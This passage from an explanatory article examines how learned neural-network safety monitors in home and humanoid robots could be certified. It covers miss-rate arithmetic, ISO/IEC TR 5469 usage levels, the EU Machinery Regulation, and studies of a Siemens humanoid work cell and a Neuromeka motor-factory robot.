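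With one exit a day, D is 1/24. If one exit in 100 is dangerous, the monitor misses 8% of those, and nothing else protects people, then r is about 3.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> before counting hardware faults. That is one unstopped event in about three and a half years, or 33 times the limit for level d. An independent force limit or scanner that stopped 99 of every 100 remaining events would bring the rate down to 3.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, within the limit. Without such a device, the monitor would have to miss no more than about 0.24% of dangerous exits to meet the limit.

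Every factor needs its own evidence, and the evidence for h is the weakest because nobody appears to have measured how often a domain exit would injure someone. Researchers have measured m on failed attempts of all kinds, most of them harmless. Multiplying by b is valid only if the two protections fail independently, and if they share a camera, both can fail in the same dark kitchen. A careful version of this calculation would give an assessor something to examine, but it would not give the monitor a performance level, because ISO 13849-1 has no rule for including a network's miss rate.

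### The standards and the law in late 2026

ISO revised its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards* describes this as the first major revision since 2011 and reports that it adds explicit requirements for functional safety. Home robots come under ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the replacement became a final draft in July 2025 and was still awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft covers physical contact between robots and people and adds information on functional safety.

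Robots that balance have no safety standard of their own yet. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a committee draft in June 2026 and does not cover homes. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, so the standard is unlikely to appear before mid-2028.

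For AI in safety functions, the main document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469 that was still current in August 2026. India adopted the text unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It then sorts uses of AI by their influence on safety. Its definitions would apply to the home robot's monitor roughly as follows:

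| What the learned monitor does | Usage level |
|---|---|
| Makes the robot put the kettle down before a child is scalded | A1, automated decisions inside a safety function |
| Checks the laser scanner for faults and reports them | A2, diagnosis inside a safety function |
| Slows the robot in unfamiliar rooms, so that the certified stop has to act less often | C, indirect influence on a safety function |
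| Logs dropped towels and cannot affect any safety function | D, no influence |

TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards, and Class II can meet them with additional methods. No sufficient methods were known for Class III when TR 5469 was published. Deep networks are more likely to be in Class II or III. At level D, the maker can apply the existing standards whatever the class, which fits the view that learned monitors should be used only for quality. But a monitor that slows the robot is already at level C, where there is no accepted way for a Class III network to meet the standards.

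The scheme also restricts levels A to C to models that learn only during development. Some of the monitors described earlier adjust their own thresholds after deployment, so they would have trouble qualifying.

TR 5469 is a report with no binding requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, to follow it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions around AI. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples. The comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any of the three parts.

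The law may take effect before the specification is ready. The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, replacing the 2006 directive (Pilz, 2023), and EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that it applies directly in every member state. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess. Two of them cover safety functions provided by machine learning, one for separate safety components and one for systems built into the machine. The regulation therefore permits learned safety functions but does not let the maker approve them alone.

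Both categories cover only systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation does not define. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the phrase might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the far more common ones whose parameters are fixed after training. A monitor with a self-adjusting threshold fits the wording better than one that stays fixed. The categories also apply only to systems that ensure safety functions, which may tempt makers to describe a monitor as a quality aid while relying on it for safety.

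### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

The case for conventional devices assumes that a robot has a stop that engineers can certify. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, August 2026) shows that this assumption fits a two-legged robot badly. The team built a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carried a small cube between two workstations. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sent the robot a stop command by radio.

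An ordinary machine stops safely when a switch cuts its power, and stays safe without electricity or computation. A humanoid that loses power mid-step falls, possibly onto someone nearby. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which lasts only as long as its sensors, motors and balance software keep working. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap.

Ding and colleagues located the gap by comparing the cell with a Siemens example of a conventional emergency stop. There, the whole chain fails dangerously at a rate of 7.35 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, well within level e, and the two power switches at its end contribute 1.45 × 10<sup>−9</sup> of that. In place of those switches, the humanoid has a radio link, an ordinary onboard computer and the manufacturer's balance software, and nobody has established a failure rate for that part of the chain. They therefore do not claim certification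 for the complete system.

A hard stop can also cause the fall it is meant to prevent. With both feet on the ground the robot can halt quickly, but with one foot in the air it generally has to finish the step first. The mechanical stop took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. Using the measured radio delay, the researchers estimated a worst case of about 1.1 seconds for the full chain. If the radio delay is instead the 192 milliseconds that the link's watchdog timer allows, the listed worst cases add up to nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the cell.

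The researchers interrupted the robot's connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve trials without a fall are still compatible with a true fall rate of up to 22%. They left false stops and stopping distance at different speeds to be measured in a later study.

The robot also had its own laser-based obstacle stop, which they kept out of the safety argument because nobody had established its reliability. They take a similar view of a learned monitor that some of them helped develop, which predicts whether the robot can still reach a balanced stop so that it can begin stopping in time. The monitor could lower the risk, but learning its predictions from data does not establish the failure rate that certification requires. A humanoid maker who avoids learned monitors therefore still has no fully certified alternative.

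### A learned safety monitor in a motor factory

Some companies already use learned monitors around people without claiming that the monitors are safety functions. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the South Korean company Neuromeka, describes a two-armed robot on an electric-motor production line. One arm inserted cables into a circuit board and the other soldered them. The robot ran without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes and finished 108 motors, while workers came to load and unload parts every 12 to 15 minutes.

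A laser sensor at the corner of the workstation measured the surroundings in three dimensions, and a neural network predicted where obstacles were. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed if obstacles occupied more than 0.1% of a surrounding zone, and stopped if they occupied more than 0.1% of the inner zone. Kim and colleagues chose a learned monitor because simpler stop-and-go rules had often interrupted the work. They describe it as a research prototype that would need much more rigorous validation before certification.

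The outer zone reached only 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, which a walking person crosses in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The design therefore depends partly on contact at the slower speed being harmless, and Kim and colleagues set that speed with the power and force limits in mind. Those limits address the force of a collision but not a burn from the soldering iron on the second arm, the kind of hazard that concerns defenders of learned monitors.

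The run is good evidence that the system can work alongside people for a shift, but weak evidence about rare errors. Even if the monitor made no dangerous mistakes in 5.2 hours, its true rate of such mistakes could be as high as about one every two hours, at 95% confidence.

The same deployment shows why learned checks suit quality control. In two of 324 cable operations, the check registered a successful insertion too early and the cable came loose. Workers found both faults at the normal inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds. An error rate of 0.6% is acceptable when a person inspects every motor afterwards, but not when an error could scald someone, because a later inspection can't undo the injury.

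### Routes to assurance

The most practical route is to put a simple certified channel beside the learned one. For the kettle, the certified channel could use a temperature sensor in the gripper, a tilt sensor in the wrist and the laser scanner to enforce written limits on how the robot carries anything hot. The learned monitor would watch the same task and could add stops but never cancel one. If it could cancel the scanner's stops, a mistake such as classifying a crawling child as a cat would become dangerous.

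Engineers can calculate the reliability of this protection, but it covers only hazards that a simple sensor can measure, which excludes the drain cleaner. The response needs certification as well. Putting a kettle down takes a controlled movement, and if the learned policy makes that movement, the certified chain doesn't include it.

A maker can also claim that the robot hands over a drink only after recognising one of 20 approved containers, in good light and at close range, rather than that the monitor recognises every dangerous bottle. The dangerous error is then to accept an unapproved bottle, and about 3,000 presentations of such bottles without one acceptance would support a rate below one in 1,000. Kim and colleagues favour a similar approach to the robot's work, which they divided into small steps that engineers could verify separately.

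The restriction makes the robot less useful, and the 3,000 bottles are still only the ones the testers thought of. Other devices must also confirm that the light and distance are within the range the claim covers. An assessor would then have to decide, without a published specification, which additional methods are enough for a Class II network.

The remaining route is field evidence, which the maker gathers by running the monitor on many robots, without relying on it for safety, and counting the dangerous events it misses. To show a miss rate below one per million hours with 95% confidence, the fleet needs about 3 million hours without a miss, which 1,000 robots running day and night would complete in about four months. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

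This is the only route that tests the monitor on hazards nobody listed, but the hours count only if someone notices each miss. If a child steps back from a tilting kettle in time, the miss goes unrecorded unless the robot or a parent reports it. Robots must also be safe by other means while they collect the evidence, so their makers may keep them away from the hot drinks the evidence is supposed to cover. If the maker retrained the monitor every month, 1,000 robots would complete only 720,000 hours with each version, about a quarter of the total. The count would then have to start again unless the maker could show that the old hours still applied to the new network.
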